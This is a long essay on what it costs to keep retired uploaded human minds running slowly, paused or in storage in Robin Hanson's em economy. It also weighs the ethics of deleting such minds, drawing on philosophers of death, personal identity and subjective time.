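Rosenthal and colleagues expected storage prices to fall more slowly. The disk industry had once planned on fitting 40 percent more data on a disk each year, but by 2012 it predicted no more than 20. They also found that customers had received little of the earlier savings. Raw disk prices had fallen at least 30 percent a year for three decades, while the headline prices of the main cloud storage services had fallen by at most 3 percent a year since launch, partly because moving to a competitor was expensive. The formula uses the price the mind pays, not the owner's cost of supplying the service. At a 5 percent return, the mind would need 2.5 years of upkeep set aside if its price fell at the disk rate, and 12.5 years if it fell at the cloud rate.

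*Archival Storage* (2025), a talk given at Berkeley, reports that Seagate forecast in 2008 that a new kind of disk would reach the market the next year, but the disk was only starting to ship to the largest customers in 2025. The talk also compares what three cloud companies charge to take in a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), keep it for a year and return it. Over six years, only Amazon's service became significantly cheaper in real terms. Amazon's charge for storage alone fell by a factor of nearly six, which is close to a halving every two years. The fast rate is therefore possible, but a mind stored with another company might not have benefited from it.

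Storing a petabyte for a year cost $10,900 at Amazon, $13,200 at Google and $22,000 at Microsoft. Retrieving it within a month cost $49,550 at Amazon, more than four years of storage, and $210,810 at Google. A paused mind that had saved just enough for storage might never be able to afford to wake up. The talk defines archival data as data that can no longer "earn its keep" on readily accessible storage, and this description also fits Alice.

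### A human-speed year in dollars

The $10 a day in Alice's example is an assumption. A rough estimate of the current cost requires the price of processing and how much processing a brain needs.

Epoch gives a 2025 price of $26,000 for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that, by Epoch's figures, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. Spread over five years, the chip costs $5,200 a year. Hanson's expectations suggest doubling that to cover energy and cooling, which gives about $10,000 a year for every 10¹⁵ operations per second.

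The second input is much less certain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a reference value of 10¹⁶ operations per second for one brain, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and states that this much computing would not necessarily reproduce a mind. This value is best read as a low estimate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three higher ones from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They differ in whether an emulation has to simulate only the firing of neurons, the electrical behaviour of each cell, or the cell's chemistry as well.

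The last two columns below are calculated from these inputs. The final column shows how long prices would have to keep halving every two years before $10 a day could pay for a mind at speed 1,000.

| What the estimate covers | Operations per second | Processing for one human-speed year | Years until speed 1,000 costs $10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value for a brain | 10¹⁶ (10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷) | $100,000 ($10,000 to $1 million) | 29 (23 to 36) |
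| Firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | $10 million | 43 |
| Electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | $100 billion | 69 |
| Cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $100 trillion | 89 |

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level. For the firing of neurons, they gave 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. A thousand H100s would have cost $26 million in 2025. If that price halves every two years, it will reach $1 million in about 2034. The actual date therefore seems to fall between the two forecasts, if peak sixteen-bit performance is good enough for emulation.

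The range from $10,000 to $100 trillion affects when uploaded minds become affordable much more than whether a retired one is affordable. Nobody would run Alice commercially at speed 1,000 until her pay covered the cost, and by then a year at human speed would need only a thousandth of the processing. The last column should worry her. If uploads have to wait for another forty or ninety years of falling prices, they may arrive just as prices stop falling, and her endowment will be enough only if prices keep falling for at least a few years after that.

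Minds also need memory. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts a brain's storage at about a petabyte. At $1.90 per gigabit, a petabyte of DRAM costs $15 million, or $3 million a year over five years, about thirty times the $100,000 for processing in the first row. If a thousand minds take turns on it, each pays about $3,000. Each mind also needs storage between turns, and even Amazon's archive, which is too slow for minds that run every day, costs $10,900. At current prices, then, a retired mind could live at human speed for little more than the cost of its processing only if it shared DRAM with other minds.

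### More minds for the same hardware

Cheaper hardware also attracts more bidders. In Hanson's economy, however cheap processors become, there is always another copy who could use the ones Alice occupies. The memory shortage shows how new users can price out existing ones. AI data centres outbid everyone else, and shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 percent. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that the large cloud companies will spend 47 percent of their capital budgets on memory and flash storage in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

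If rents follow the falling cost of making hardware, Alice's endowment still works, because a new worker has no reason to pay more than the cost of a new machine. The endowment fails if workers compete for something that factories can't make more of. MIT IDE's interview with Hanson describes ems crowding into a few very dense cities, where space at least would be scarce. If the rent on that space rises as fast as savings grow, no finite sum covers it indefinitely, and a retired mind would have to own its space or live somewhere cheaper.

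There is also the question of how much hardware all the retired minds would take up together. Let the number of workers grow at a steady rate, and let a fixed fraction of them retire in each period. After a while the retired minds grow at the same rate as the workers, which can happen only if their number, for each worker, equals the retirement rate divided by the growth rate. Multiplying by what each one costs gives

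hardware of slowed minds ÷ hardware of workers = (slowed cost ÷ working cost) × (retirement rate ÷ growth rate)

This derivation is not Hanson's, and it rests on simple assumptions: every worker who retires slows to human speed and stays there, none of them ever dies, pauses or goes back to work, and the two kinds of upkeep fall in price together.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson also guessed that the em economy would double about every month, which is a continuous monthly growth rate of 0.69. If there is one retirement per worker per month, and a slowed mind costs a thousandth as much to run as a worker, the retired minds' hardware costs 0.001 × 1 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.14 percent, as much as the workers' hardware. That is $1.44 for every $1,000 spent on workers. Retired minds outnumber workers, but their total cost is small because most of them retired recently and each uses so little hardware.

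If savings grow as fast as the economy, the share of her working upkeep that Alice has to save is also 0.14 percent. She needs to save only 44 days of human-speed upkeep, even if prices never fall, which equals about an hour's upkeep at speed 1,000. This is far less than the 22 hours in the first example because her savings double every month instead of every fourteen years. A small saver might not get a return close to that.

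This result depends on slowing cutting upkeep by close to a thousandfold. At the unfavourable prices considered earlier, where each retired mind keeps its own fast memory, slowing cuts upkeep only about 29-fold, and the retired minds use about 5 percent as much hardware as the workers. That may still be tolerable, but it is no longer negligible.

### Copies that last a day

The 0.14 percent figure applies to minds with long careers. Hanson told MIT IDE that most ems would be "spurs", which last only a few hours before they end or retire.

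Suppose every worker is a copy that works for one subjective day, about 86 seconds at speed 1,000, and then retires to human speed. Each working place now produces a thousand retirements a day instead of one a month. With the other assumptions unchanged, the retired copies need about 44 times as much hardware as all the workers put together. If the copies work for six subjective hours instead of a day, they need 176 times as much. This is because a copy that worked for one subjective day uses as much processing on each day of retirement as it did in its whole working life. No economy could sustain this for long, and an employer who had to pay for it would stop making short-lived copies.

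Running the copies at human speed would therefore use too much processing. To stay at 1 percent of the workers' processing, they would have to run at about 1/4,400 of human speed and would experience two hours per calendar year. At 0.14 percent, the figure for the long careers, they would experience about 17 minutes.

Even pausing retired copies could be expensive, because there would be about 44,000 of them for each copy at work. With Hanson's middle estimate of base speed, storage is cheap enough that this doesn't matter. With the unfavourable prices, disks for all the retired copies cost about one and a half times as much as the workers' hardware. An owner could reduce this cost by storing only the differences between each copy and its original, which are presumably small after a single day, though nobody knows how small.

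### When growth stops

An economy that doubled every month for ten years would grow by a factor of about 10³⁶. Even if Hanson's estimate is right, growth at that rate has to end within a few years of outside time, and most of a slowed mind's retirement would come after that.

If the number of workers stays constant, and each worker retires after a month and is replaced by a fresh copy, the retired minds become a growing share of the population, with one more added each month for every worker. If each retired mind needs a thousandth of a worker's upkeep, the retired minds will use as much hardware as the workers after about 83 years. If each keeps its own fast memory and needs a twenty-ninth of a worker's upkeep, this takes a little over two years.

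Their savings would come under pressure over the same period. Without growth, the return on capital would probably fall, and hardware that has stopped improving stops getting cheaper, so both terms in the endowment formula would shrink. A mind that had saved 2.5 years of upkeep because it expected prices to fall would run out of money in less than three years if prices stayed constant and its savings earned 1 percent from its first day. If prices had halved every two years for its first decade, it would be much better off, because its upkeep would have fallen to about a thirtieth of its original cost.

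One remedy is to make fewer new copies, and another is for the retired minds to slow down further as their numbers grow. Suppose that 83 years after growth stops, the retired minds agree never to use more hardware than the workers do, and to share it equally. Each then runs at a speed of 83 divided by the number of years since growth stopped. If Alice retired at about the time growth stopped, she has lived 83 years of retirement when the agreement begins. She lives another 57 in the next 83 outside years and another 57 in the 166 after that, with each further 57 taking twice as long as the last. In principle the total has no limit, but every mind still needs storage however slowly it runs. At the unfavourable prices, disks for the retired minds alone would cost as much as all the workers' hardware after about 2,500 years.

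## What deletion destroys and slowing preserves

Whoever pays for a retired mind has to judge what deletion would destroy and whether that is worth the cost of keeping.

### Whether an uploaded mind's death would matter

People give several reasons why killing somebody matters morally. She has conscious experiences. She has interests, so her life can go better or worse for her. She is a person, who can reason, plan and make her own decisions, and so has rights that a mouse lacks. If an uploaded adult were conscious, she would probably have interests and personhood too, because the model of her brain would include her memories, plans and habits of thought. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether uploads would be conscious. The physicist Adrian Kent writes in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that emulations without consciousness presumably have no ethical weight.

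Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) mentions two well-known thinkers whose views imply that an ordinary computer running a model of Alice's brain might have no experiences at all. The philosopher John Searle ties the mind to special causal powers of biological brains. The physicist Roger Penrose ties it to microtubules, structures inside neurons that he thinks exploit exotic effects of quantum gravity. Kent is undecided. He points out that there are no firm facts about consciousness, and that whether a system is conscious could depend on its physical material as well as its organisation.

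*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the probability that such minds are possible in principle was 90 percent, and the most common answer was 100. The median was 88 percent for brain simulations and 70 percent for machine-learning systems. Some participants imagined replacing a brain's parts one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If consciousness needed biology, they argued, it would have to disappear at some point while the person went on thinking and talking as before, which seems implausible. Sceptics replied that consciousness probably isn't any kind of computation, or that it may need a biological substrate.

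The survey ran in February and March 2025 and had 67 participants, 66 of whom answered the question about possibility. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited them through research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. They warn that this probably gave them too many people who think digital minds are plausible or important. A broader group might well be more doubtful. They cite a 2020 survey in which about 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does rather than what it is made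 of. No other view had more support, but that share is still far below 88 percent.

The 88 percent is also not the chance that Alice is conscious, because participants judged only whether some brain simulation could in principle have experiences. A firm that sells programming by the hour might strip its emulations down until they lacked whatever consciousness requires. But anyone deciding about Alice would have evidence that the participants lacked, because they could talk to her, and as an emulation she would be more than a mimic.

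### A cheap precaution

Somebody who is unsure whether Alice is conscious can still decide what to do with her. Deleting her if she is conscious kills a person, or does something close to it, while slowing her down if she isn't wastes only a little money. At the prices assumed so far, with computing costs that halve every two years, an endowment of about $9 keeps her running at human speed for good. If the chance that she is conscious is 88 percent, that is about $10 per death prevented, on average. At a 1 percent chance it is about $900, and even at one in a million it is $9 million.

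The precaution costs more when slowing saves less. If slowing cuts her upkeep only 29-fold and computing never gets cheaper, the endowment is about $2,500. At a 1 percent chance that she is conscious, that is $250,000 per expected death prevented. For copies that work one subjective day and retire, the precaution isn't cheap at any plausible price, because the retired copies would soon need far more hardware than the workers.

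The argument has a deeper problem. The mind that would rent the hardware in Alice's place is also an emulation, and about as likely to be conscious as she is. If a new mind's life could make up for the loss of hers, which is disputed, doubt about consciousness would discount both lives equally and favour neither. So the argument is strong if the owner would spend the savings on something other than minds, but much weaker if the owner would spend them on running another emulation.

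It also assumes that her life would be worth living. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive overall, though that question had them imagine minds created through machine learning. If Alice turned out to be conscious and miserable, running her slowly would have preserved the misery. A paused mind can't suffer, so pausing is safer if somebody will restart her once the doubts are resolved.

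### Why death is bad for the one who dies

Even if Alice is conscious, it isn't obvious how deletion harms her, particularly if it is painless and she doesn't see it coming. Epicurus argued that death doesn't harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls this perhaps the most influential argument for that view. If Epicurus was right, deletion doesn't harm Alice, but murder doesn't harm its human victims either, so uploads are in the same position as humans.

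The usual reply, which Thomas Nagel defended, is that death is bad because it deprives a person of good life she would otherwise have had. On the simplest version of this view, the more good life she loses, the worse her death is.

How much deletion takes from Alice depends on how long she would otherwise have run. If nobody would pay to run her at any speed, deleting her today deprives her of only a few days. If somebody could keep her at human speed for $3.65 a year, it deprives her of decades or centuries. The same act of deletion therefore becomes worse as slowing gets cheaper. Slowing takes nothing from her that she could have kept, because she couldn't afford to go on at speed 1,000. It spreads her remaining life over more outside time, and she loses some of that life only if the hardware fails or the money runs out before she has lived it. A pause takes nothing from her either, provided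 it ends and she gets to live the rest of her life.

Another account starts from what the person wants. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* (1992), takes it from Bernard Williams, who distinguished conditional from categorical desires. A conditional desire, such as wanting to scratch an itch, gives no reason to go on living, because the person would be just as content if the itch went away. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book, gives the person a reason to stay alive to satisfy it. On this account, death is bad because it stops people from satisfying categorical desires about their own lives.

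Epicurus could also answer that death removes desires rather than frustrating them, and a desire that no longer exists can't go unsatisfied. McMahan replies that if somebody erased a woman's wish to finish her book and left her alive, she would have lost something, whether or not she noticed. He doesn't see why the loss should stop counting when she disappears too.

Deletion prevents Alice from satisfying any of her categorical desires, while slowing still lets her satisfy most of them. She can't stay in the same conversation as colleagues who still run at speed 1,000, but if she wants to know what becomes of her biological sister's grandchildren, retirement at human speed suits her better than work did. Pausing doesn't change her desires, but some of them become impossible to satisfy while she is paused. She would wake up to find the grandchildren old or dead.

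On the desire account, a lender could select minds that want nothing beyond the task in hand, copy them, and delete each copy when it finished, and the copies would lose nothing because they would have no categorical desires left. McMahan's main objection to the account, that people lose future goods they don't yet want, applies directly to these copies. He gives the example of people who agree to have a child only to please a partner and then find that parenthood matters more to them than anything they cared about before. A teenager who dies has mostly lost goods of this kind. The same is true of a copy that cares only about its afternoon's work, if it would have come to care about other things in retirement.

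*The Time-Relative Account of Interests* sets out McMahan's own theory, which keeps the idea of a lost future but discounts it. The strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and how closely she is tied, psychologically, to the person who would enjoy it. The main ties are the memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits that carry over, and they normally weaken with time. The theory explains why the death of a young adult seems worse than the death of a fetus, though the fetus loses more years. Almost nothing connects the fetus's mind to the adult it would have become.

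This limits how much deletion can take from a retired mind. Suppose the strength of Alice's ties to her own future halves with every 20 years she lives through. An endless retirement then matters as much to her now as about 29 years (20 ÷ ln 2) at full strength, and the first century accounts for 28 of them. She would care a great deal about getting a century of slow life rather than nothing, but very little about getting a million years rather than a century.

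The ties between a mind's earlier and later selves probably weaken with experience rather than with the time that passes outside. A mind running at a hundredth of human speed hardly changes in a calendar year, and a paused mind doesn't change at all. So after a century, a slowed mind would be as close to its present self as other people are to theirs after a year.

McMahan also counts two mental states as psychologically connected only if they are states of the same working brain matter. If somebody painlessly destroyed his body and made a perfect replica at the same moment, he says, he would have no self-interested reason to care what happened to the replica. An uploaded mind has no brain matter, and the nearest equivalent is presumably the hardware it runs on. On a strict reading, every move to another machine would then end the mind. Moving Alice to a cheaper server would amount to deleting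 her and starting a replica, and so would loading her from disk for her daily turn on a shared machine. Only slowing her down on the processors she already has would keep her alive, and that saves much less.

Few people who expect to live as uploads could accept the requirement that the original brain continue, since by that standard their own scan would already have ended them. The part about degrees can perhaps stand without this requirement. But the two were supposed to support each other, and *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* argues that together they instead leave it unclear what makes death bad, especially because of the brain requirement.

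Deletion may be wrong for reasons beyond what it takes from the mind. McMahan considers a man who can't live beyond tomorrow and will spend the time lying in bed. Killing him painlessly takes almost nothing from him but still seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains that the killer fails to respect him as an autonomous person with rights. The same would be true of deleting a copy of Alice with an hour left on its contract. The copy has all her memories from before the split, so it may remember agreeing to end when the job was done. That agreement surely counts for something, but it is less clear how much it counts if the copy has since changed its mind.

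### Deleting one copy among many

Alice has a million near-identical siblings, and some people would say that deleting her leaves her alive in all of them.

The best-known argument of this kind is Derek Parfit's. In a case he called Division, a surgeon transplants each half of a man's brain into the body of one of his two identical brothers, whose own hemispheres have been destroyed. Either half alone would have been enough for him to survive. When both transplants succeed, there are two people afterwards, and he can't be both of them. Parfit concluded that the man no longer exists but hasn't lost what matters in survival, because his memories, character and plans continue in each of the others. On Parfit's early view, as McMahan describes it, it doesn't matter what makes a later mind resemble an earlier one, so even a perfect replica would preserve what matters.

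According to Kent, Parfit gave little importance to the doubling of the years to be lived, and considered division about as good as ordinary survival, perhaps slightly better or worse. Kent asks whether an extra copy adds any value at all. He imagines running the same life many times on isolated computers, with the same inputs and random numbers, so that every run is identical. He calls the view that the second run adds no value "replication futility", and the milder view that it adds less than a different person's life would "replication inferiority". He then argues that small differences between the runs, such as a shade of colour here and there, can't change the value much, so if identical copies add little, nearly identical ones do too.

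He also points out that counting copies is harder than it looks. Someone could split every wire of a computer lengthwise and claim to have two computers doing the same thing, but it isn't obvious that this would turn one mind into two.

Exolymph (2016), a newsletter, takes the opposing view that each copy is a self-aware, intelligent mind, so killing five of them is wrong even if they are identical. Pain gives this view a good deal of support, because a copy who is being hurt is not helped by her sibling feeling fine. She alone would also have felt the future she loses by being deleted. A follower of Parfit can reply that the copy has reason to care about her sibling's future nearly as much as her own, but this may not console her while she waits for deletion.

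Kent's thought experiment is about which lives to create, and his conclusions don't carry over easily to deletion. Someone can think a second identical Alice was hardly worth creating and still think it is wrong to kill her once she exists. Similarly, most people see no duty to have another child but a very strict duty not to kill one.

How much the copies have diverged also matters. Suppose two copies of Alice split when she was 40 subjective years old, and the owner is about to delete one and keep the other.

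If two copies split an hour ago, they share all but the last hour of their lives. On Parfit's view, deleting one of them is about as bad as forgetting an hour, which is how some of Hanson's copies thought of eviction. On the view that each running copy is a separate subject, deleting one kills someone, and it makes no difference that she has existed separately for only an hour.

After a year apart, an upload and her sibling copy still share about 98 percent of their lives. The 2 percent the sibling lacks is recent and includes whatever the upload is in the middle of, such as a half-learned language, a quarrel, or a friendship with someone the sibling has never met. On Parfit's view, deleting her is therefore a real but partial loss.

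After thirty years the shared part is down to 57 percent, which probably overstates how much they have in common, because most people at 70 have forgotten a lot of what happened before they were 40. The survivor is something like a twin sister who remembers the same childhood. The two views nearly agree here, since the deleted copy has very little of what Parfit thought mattered in survival.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a similar series of cases involving backups. Shriya, a conscious machine, dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup, and has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel then supposes that the backup is ten years old, and then that it dates from when she was five. In that last case, the accident looks much more like an ordinary death. He asks whether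 death is a matter of degree, and whether the new Shriya has to keep a promise the old one made after the backup. He suggests that perhaps she should if the gap is five months, but maybe not if it is five years.

The restored Shriya goes home to her partner and her possessions. If Alice is deleted, nobody returns to her life in this way, because her surviving sibling already has a life of her own. Alice's friends lose her even if the sibling is willing to meet them.

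All of this happens quickly by an outside clock. At speed 1,000, an hour takes 3.6 seconds, a year takes just under nine hours and thirty years take eleven days. Hanson guesses that a typical career would take a month, which is about 83 subjective years. Unless their owner copied them recently, most of the Alices would be closer to the thirty-year case than to the hour. They may have diverged less than human twins do over thirty years, since they have all been writing the same sort of program for the same employer, but it is hard to believe they would still be one person after decades.

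### Aaronson's rule about irreversible destruction

Aaronson, a computer scientist, wanted a rule for uploads that didn't depend on knowing whether they were conscious. His essay explores the idea that physics prevents anyone from copying a biological brain exactly, which he takes seriously but remains sceptical of. An obvious objection is that people might use this idea to justify killing emulations for lacking some special ingredient. He answers by opposing any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts, perspectives or ideas, "except possibly by their owner". He considers the destruction worse the more valuable the thing was, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace.

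From this he concludes that deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, because society loses a unique store of knowledge and experience. If other copies exist, somebody can restore the deleted one, so deletion "seems at worst like property damage".

The second conclusion holds only if the surviving copy is in the same state. Aaronson describes a climber who makes backups before a dangerous trip, comes home safe and finds them an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither. Those backups have never run, so all they contain that the climber lacks is her exact state on the day she made them. A copy of Alice that has worked for thirty years contains thirty years of thoughts that exist nowhere else. Those thoughts took a long time to create and are hard to replace, which by Aaronson's standard makes destroying them very serious. The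 rule gives a better answer if it measures what is unique to each copy instead of drawing a sharp line between the last copy and the others. Deleting the hour-old copy would then be close to property damage, while deleting the one that has worked for thirty years would be close to murder.

Aaronson presumably means the exception for owners to let a person destroy her own ideas. In Hanson's economy, a lender who holds the title to Alice's hardware, and perhaps to Alice, might take it as permission to delete her.

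A rule against destroying information also treats a miserable mind and a happy one alike. It allows a pause that lasts forever, because the pause destroys nothing. An owner could stop every copy of Alice at once, keep one complete file and a record of how each of the others differs from it, and never run any of them again. As a minimum, this is much better than deletion, and it is cheap, but it isn't obvious that it does the Alices any good.

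### A pause that nobody lifts

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death imagines a machine with nearly all the psychological attributes of a person and asks whether it would die if someone switched it off. A later version says that a man whom doctors freeze and then revive is in suspended animation while frozen, not dead. It would be natural to say the same about a paused Alice, as long as she wakes up.

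If she never runs again, the pause is no different from deletion on the accounts of why death is bad. She gets none of the good life she would otherwise have had, she satisfies none of her desires, and she has no future to be tied to. She doesn't experience the wait in either case. The pause adds only the chance of a restart.

That chance depends on two rates. Suppose that in each year there is some small probability that somebody restarts her, and another that her stored state is lost through decay, bankruptcy or carelessness. Then, roughly,

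chance of ever waking = restart rate ÷ (restart rate + loss rate)

If the restart rate and the loss rate are both 1 percent a year, she has an even chance of being restarted before she is lost. If the restart rate is a tenth of a percent, her chance falls to 9 percent. Very safe storage, with a loss rate of a hundredth of a percent, would raise it to about 91 percent. But no storage helps if the restart rate is zero, and it may well be close to zero for a programmer whose language went out of use decades ago and whose friends have all retired or been deleted.

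It is hard to say when such a pause becomes a death. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the term "threshold death" for the point in dying when extinction is certain given the resources available to prevent it. A paused mind could pass that point with its state fully intact, for example if it had enough money for storage but not for retrieval and nobody would pay the difference. It could also cross back if a benefactor turned up or prices fell. That is a reason to prefer even a hopeless-looking pause to deletion, because people are bad at predicting what will be hopeless in a hundred years.

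If Alice runs slowly, nobody has to decide to restart her. She goes on living unless someone acts to stop her, and she gets some life before any accident. At a loss rate of 1 percent a year, she lasts 100 outside years on average. That is 100 years of life at human speed, one year at a hundredth of human speed, and about a third of a second at Hanson's middle estimate of base speed, which is no better than a pause. So slowing addresses the worry only at speeds that give her time to live through something worth having.

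Speed also affects whether she can speak up for herself. At human speed she can read her contract, write to a lawyer and notice that the owner has changed. If she ran at a millionth of human speed, the owner could go bankrupt before she finished a sentence.

A compromise is to pause her and wake her on fixed dates. Running her for one day a year at human speed uses the same processing as running her continuously at 1/365 of human speed, and at the prices assumed for Alice it costs about a cent a year on top of storage. On that day she could talk to people at their own pace, check on her money, and ask to wake sooner or stay paused longer.

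## What a slowed life is worth to the mind that lives it

Whether Alice would want to run slowly depends partly on how it would feel. Her thoughts would seem to come at their usual pace, because everything in her brain model would slow by the same factor, including whatever she uses to judge how long a thought takes. She would notice the change only by looking at the outside world.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an upload running at speed 1,000 that watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. The upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug is still falling. If Alice slows from speed 1,000 to speed 1, mugs fall the way she remembers from her biological childhood, and her former colleagues, still at speed 1,000, live a year in just under nine of her hours. At a hundredth of human speed, she would see the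 sun cross the sky in about seven minutes, and a mug would go from the table to pieces on the floor too fast for her to see it fall. In a virtual house that ran at her own speed, everything would look normal except the dates on her letters.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), likewise thinks that time probably feels neither fast nor slow to a human, a hummingbird or an emulation running at its normal speed. But switching to a slower speed could be unpleasant. He discusses a theory that time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. If the theory is right, Alice, who is used to an almost motionless world, would at first feel that everything outside was rushing past her.

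### Subjective time or clock time

Suppose a pleasant afternoon lasts four hours for Alice and 400 hours by the wall clock. It isn't obvious whether the afternoon is worth four hours of pleasure to her or 400.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an upload's prison sentence should be measured in objective or subjective time. For an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, four years by an outside clock would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half. They also ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast mind's pain than a human's, since the fast mind suffers for longer during each second of delay. Their "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time" holds that where the length of an experience matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Subjective duration here depends on how fast the mind runs, not on how much time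 it thinks has passed. Somebody on cocaine may feel that hours have passed, but the basic speed of her brain has probably hardly changed.

If they are right, a subjective year is worth the same to Alice at any speed, other things equal, and slowing her down only spreads those years over more calendar time.

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom assumes that it is good to satisfy people's desires. He argues that a desire counts for more the longer someone holds it, because otherwise people who often changed their minds would count for more than people who didn't. Now suppose someone halts an upload and keeps its state in memory. If outside time counted, the upload could make any wish as important as it liked by staying halted for long enough. A man who wanted to be king could sleep for many millennia and wake up with a claim that outweighed everyone else's. Bostrom finds this absurd,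 so he concludes that time in a pause adds nothing. But a slow upload is equivalent to a fast one that pauses between every two ticks of the processor's clock. Those tiny pauses add nothing either, so a slow mind's desires gain weight only in proportion to its speed.

Mogensen's challenge concerns pleasant and unpleasant experiences, mainly pain. He argues that no plausible account of felt duration makes it matter for its own sake. One theory holds that a pain feels longer when the sufferer thinks faster relative to outside events, but the pace of her thoughts seems irrelevant to how bad the pain is. Another holds that experience comes in separate frames, as in a film, and that a pain feels longer when it takes up more frames. Mogensen sees no reason why dividing a pain into more frames should make it worse, unless there are unconscious gaps between the frames and a higher frame rate leaves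 less time for the gaps. The pain would then be worse because it fills more clock time.

Mogensen disputes a common argument that a simulated life is equally good for the person living it at any speed. In the thought experiment behind it, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone. After her death, somebody runs the recording as a simulation, once in under an hour and once over several decades. The experiences are the same each time and she can't tell which run she is in, so according to the argument the two lives are equally good for her. Mogensen replies that "can't tell" only makes sense once we specify which moments of one life to compare with which moments of the other. If we match moments by clock time, the lives differ. If we match them by subjective time, we assume the argument's conclusion. And if any one-to-one pairing will do, a steady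 pain lasting one second is indistinguishable from one lasting two, yet the longer pain is plainly worse.

This example refutes the argument from indistinguishability but not the principle. A mind in steady pain for two seconds at a constant speed also lives through twice as much subjective time as it would in one second, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky can agree that the longer pain is worse.

Another defence of subjective time is that every run of Simone performs the same computation. Mogensen answers that abstract models of computation leave out time, which critics have treated as a defect when the models are applied to minds. A reader who replied to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to avoid relying on the theory of computation by imagining two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. That avoids the defect, but people who disagree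 about Simone will probably also disagree about the two brains.

In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary for a wider audience, Mogensen put the chance of morally relevant differences in the rate of experience between animals at 10 to 30 percent, but said his views on this weren't very stable. The researcher Jason Schukraft had put it at 70 percent. Mogensen concluded that people should give more weight than they otherwise might to slow animals, such as the leatherback turtle, and significantly less to fast digital minds. By the same reasoning, a slowed mind would get more weight.

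If clock time is the measure, an outside year of contentment is worth the same to Alice at speed 1,000 and at speed 1, so she loses none of that value by retiring. But by the same measure, three subjective seconds of contentment at Hanson's middle estimate of base speed would take about a thousand years and be worth as much as a thousand years of happy life at human speed. A headache of one subjective hour would last four days at a hundredth of human speed and be a hundred times worse than at human speed.

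The disagreement may depend on what happens between the processor's ticks. A reader commenting on Mogensen's summary pointed out that a lower clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals in a processor, and thought this wait mattered no more than a spell of unconsciousness. If so, the clock time added by slowing a mind contains no experience, and both measures give the same answer. Mogensen's paper describes another possibility, in which each state of consciousness lasts until the next one replaces it, like the picture on a liquid crystal screen. In that case, a slow mind's pleasures and pains would fill the extra time.

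This would make a large difference to retired minds that take turns on one fast machine. Such a mind lives its day in 86 seconds and spends the rest of the time on disk. By subjective time it gets as much pleasure as a mind that runs continuously at human speed, but by clock time it gets about a thousandth as much. That is hard to believe, because the two lives could contain the same thoughts in the same order. Together with the example of the happy three seconds, this is a fairly good reason to count by subjective time. A good life also involves more than pleasant feelings. Finishing a book, for example, takes a certain amount of thinking, however long that takes by the clock.

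### How slowing can shorten a life

If subjective time is what counts, a mind's remaining life is its speed multiplied by the outside time until the hardware or the society that maintains it fails. The table assumes that somebody pays for each mind until then.

| Speed | Subjective life left if the society lasts 2 more years | Subjective life left if it lasts 1,000 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 1 million years |
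| 1 | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 milliseconds | 3 seconds |

Hanson expects something close to the short case. In *The Age of Em*, he estimates that the era of ems will last a year or two, which a typical em would experience as a millennium or two. A mind that retires to human speed halfway through would have at most a year left. He notes that slow retirement is very cheap, but that the instability of em civilization limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live, as it does for biological humans. If Alice has worked for a month at speed 1,000, she has lived 83 years, and two years of retirement would add only about 2 percent to her life.

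His estimate is a rough extrapolation from the eras of foraging, farming and industry, so it could easily be wrong. Alice might also survive the end of the era. Hanson told MIT IDE that afterwards "something else may happen, I know not what", and that humans and retired ems would both care greatly what it was. If whoever runs things next keeps the retirees running, the thousand-year column may be more accurate.

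Slowing still exposes her to more danger per subjective year. Suppose the society has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each calendar year. At 1,000 times human speed, the risk in one subjective year is about a hundredth of a percent. At human speed it is 10 percent. At a hundredth of human speed, a subjective year takes a century, and she would almost certainly not survive to the end of it.

Base speed is far worse. Katja Grace wrote for AI Impacts that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". A mind running at the middle estimate of base speed since the universe began would have lived about a year. She added that even if the em economy lasted a thousand years, a mind this slow would experience an immediate jump to whatever came next.

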